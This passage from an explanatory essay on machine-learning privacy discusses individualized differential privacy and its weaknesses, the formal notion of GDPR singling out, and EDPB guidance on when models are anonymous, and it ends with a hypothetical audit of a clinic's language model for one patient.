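The difficulty comes from keeping the batches the same size. Suppose each training step should use 1% of the data on average. If half the contributors choose strict limits that allow only 0.5% of their data in each step, the developer has to use 1.5% of everyone else's. The developer then sets the noise so that each person's ε and δ still hold.

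A pair of values for ε and δ doesn't fully describe the risk. The share of members an attacker can identify depends on the false alarm rate they choose, and plotting that share against the rate gives a curve. One pair of values places only one constraint on this curve, so two training methods with the same ε and δ can put people at different levels of risk.

Kaiser and colleagues calculated how other contributors' choices of privacy limits affect the risk to someone with an ε of 8 and a δ of 10⁻¹². The largest possible gap between the share of members an attacker correctly identifies and the attacker's false alarm rate ranged from 0.15 to 0.4. If a person is equally likely to be in the training data or not, the best attacker would be right about 58% of the time with a gap of 0.15 and 70% with a gap of 0.4. The risk was highest when most other people had chosen stricter limits.

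A developer could exploit this by assigning a strict limit to everyone except the target, and a group of contributors could do the same by agreeing to choose strict limits for themselves. Kaiser and colleagues simulated the developer's attack on 1,000 records of credit card customers, training 256,000 models. They kept each target's ε at 32 and lowered everyone else's from 32 to 4. Membership became easier to detect for 62% of the targets, although their own formal guarantee had not changed.

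An ε of 32 guaranteed the targets almost no protection to begin with, because it allows the odds to change by a factor of 79 trillion. The researchers also chose very small values of δ to make the effect easier to measure, and they ran their tests on tables and images, not on language models. The calculation at ε = 8 is therefore more worrying.

One proposal is to add a third number to each person's guarantee to limit how far the curve may depart from that of ordinary private training. A developer could also use everyone's data equally often but set a separate limit on how much each record may change the weights. In theory, a person's risk then doesn't depend on other people's choices, but in the experiments some effect remained, about a tenth as large. Earlier work found that this method produces less useful models.

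Individual limits can be valid as maximums, but they don't measure a person's actual risk. They also apply to each record, so Alice would have to divide her chosen ε among the ten sequences of her diary. They help only people the developer asks, which excludes the teacher in the scraped news story.

### When does a description single someone out?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data but not anonymous information. Its preamble mentions "singling out" as one way to identify a person but doesn't define the term. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) gives it a mathematical definition.

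They say that a description isolates someone if it matches exactly one row of a dataset. This can happen by luck. If a description fits a random person with probability w, it isolates one of n random people with probability

n × w × (1 − w)^(n−1)

In a group of 365 people, the description "born on 15 March" matches exactly one person about 37% of the time. A description that fits one person in a million matches exactly one of the 365 only about 0.04% of the time. A release therefore allows singling out if someone can use it to produce very specific descriptions that match exactly one person in the data much more often than chance would.

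If the baseline were not tied to w, a procedure that published the first person's row 20% of the time would pass, because 20% is less than 37%. Cohen and Nissim reject that outcome for much the same reason that Dwork and colleagues rejected the lottery.

Cohen and Nissim prove that differential privacy prevents singling out and that k-anonymity does not. European regulators had concluded in 2014 that k-anonymity removed this risk and that differential privacy might not. Preventing singling out in each release separately is not enough, because two releases that are each safe can together reveal a whole row. In Cohen and Nissim's example, one release contains an encryption key derived from the data, and the other contains the row encrypted with that key.

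This test resembles posterior risk more than equivocation, because it compares an attacker's chance of success with and without the release. But Cohen and Nissim assume that each person has at most one row. A description that matches all ten sequences of Alice's diary and nothing else would identify her without isolating a row. An auditor of a language model would first have to group the sequences by person.

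### What European law asks of a model

Under Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024), regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it directly, or obtain them through queries, is "insignificant" for every person whose data went into training. Regulators have to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, so a public model may need stronger tests than one available only to employees.

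"Likelihood" here means probability in the everyday sense, not the technical sense used in "likelihood ratio". The standard is closer to posterior risk than to equivocation because it has to hold for each person. Mechanism A from earlier leaves an average of 19.8 bits of uncertainty out of 20, but it would fail the standard because it completely exposes one person in a hundred. The legal likelihood also depends on whether anyone could realistically gain access and make the effort needed, whereas a posterior is calculated for an observer who has already seen the result.

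The EDPB's newer draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, comes even closer to a Bayesian definition. Its three criteria are that nobody can isolate a record, link it to other data or infer something specific and meaningful about a person. The first is the old "no singling out" test under a new name, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*. Language models seldom contain records that anyone could isolate directly, so the inference criterion matters most for them.

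Under that criterion, an inference counts against a release only if it could not have come from general knowledge. If nobody can trace how the inference arose, the EDPB suggests comparing the actual release with one produced after removing everything about the person. If both releases support the inference equally well, the inference comes from the population at large. This is Kasiviswanathan and Smith's posterior-to-posterior comparison, applied to all of a person's data instead of a single record.

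The term "prior belief" could cause confusion. In a footnote, the board uses it to include what an observer could learn from the release if the person's data were left out. In most research on differential privacy, the prior is what the observer believed before seeing any release.

The draft defines a person's record as everything in the data known to relate to that person, and the same information can belong to several people's records. If a son's notes mention his mother's illness, an auditor removing her record would therefore have to remove that mention. It's less clear whether the auditor should also remove the son's flu test when the question is whether she had flu. Under the draft, information about a relative can relate to a person if someone uses it to evaluate that person, so the answer may depend on how the observer uses the test.

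An attacker doesn't need to be certain to commit a violation, and success against one person is enough. But the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) gives an example that it doesn't count as a violation, in which someone estimates the salaries of everyone in a large organisation and gets one right without knowing which. The attacker's posterior about any particular employee is too weak to act on.

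Neither document sets a number for "insignificant". But the board accepts that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tried, which fits the finding that failed attacks don't put an upper limit on what a model reveals. It therefore asks regulators to examine how the developer trained the model, including any use of differential privacy. A developer who can't document effective measures may be in breach of the law even if no attack has succeeded.

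These rules may still change. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026. EU governments have also agreed on a position on simplifying the digital rules, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data, but negotiations on the final text were still to come. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) draws on five years of supervising AI projects, but its main headings cover matters such as transparency, legal basis and the right to object, not anonymity.

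### An entry for one patient

Suppose a clinic has fine-tuned a language model on its notes without differential privacy and wants to release the weights. Clara, a patient, has epilepsy. An acquaintance knows her name, her age, and that she goes to the clinic.

The auditor asks the model 1,000 questions about Clara and records the highest probability it gives to epilepsy. The auditor then retrains the model 20 times after removing all text about her, including mentions in other patients' files, and asks each retrained model the same questions. For simplicity, the example assumes that the acquaintance adopts the model's answer as their own belief. The numbers are hypothetical.

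| Assumed prior | Posterior | Posterior without her record | Likelihood ratio | Bits memorised | Interval | Attacker's access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 3% | 21 | 3.3 | 2.3–4.3 bits | Weights, plus her name, age and clinic |

Clara can see from the prior what the auditor assumed the acquaintance knew, which in this case is only how common epilepsy is at her age. Someone could act on the posterior. A 30% chance is far from proof, but it might make an employer hesitate, and a regulator would have to decide whether it was insignificant.

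The third figure measures how much of this comes from her own data. Even if the clinic had left her out, the acquaintance could have reached 3%. The other 27 points come from text about her, and removing that text before training would have prevented them.

She can use the likelihood ratio for epilepsy against no epilepsy to consider people who know her better. A former partner who already thought epilepsy 10% likely would now think it 70% likely. Without her record, the ratio would have been about 1.5, and the partner's estimate would have risen to only 14%.

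The 3.3 bits mean that the model gives her diagnosis ten times the probability it would have had without her record. Clara would probably find "ten times" easier to understand. Reporting the acquaintance's remaining uncertainty would be more misleading, since it rose from 0.14 to 0.88 bits even though the model exposed her.

Because training is random, the 20 retrained models gave answers ranging from 1.5% to 6%, so the released model's 30% is between 5 and 20 times as high. If Clara's record had made no difference, the released model would have given the highest of the 21 answers only about one time in 21. That is reasonable evidence if the auditor chose her in advance. But if the clinic tested 10,000 patients this way, the released model would give the highest answer for about 476 of them by chance.

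Clara can see from the last entry whom the result covers. A neighbour who remembers an ambulance outside her house might think of a better question and get a higher figure. The clinic trained the model without differential privacy, so the auditor can't give Clara a maximum and should tell her that someone with the weights could reach at least 30%.
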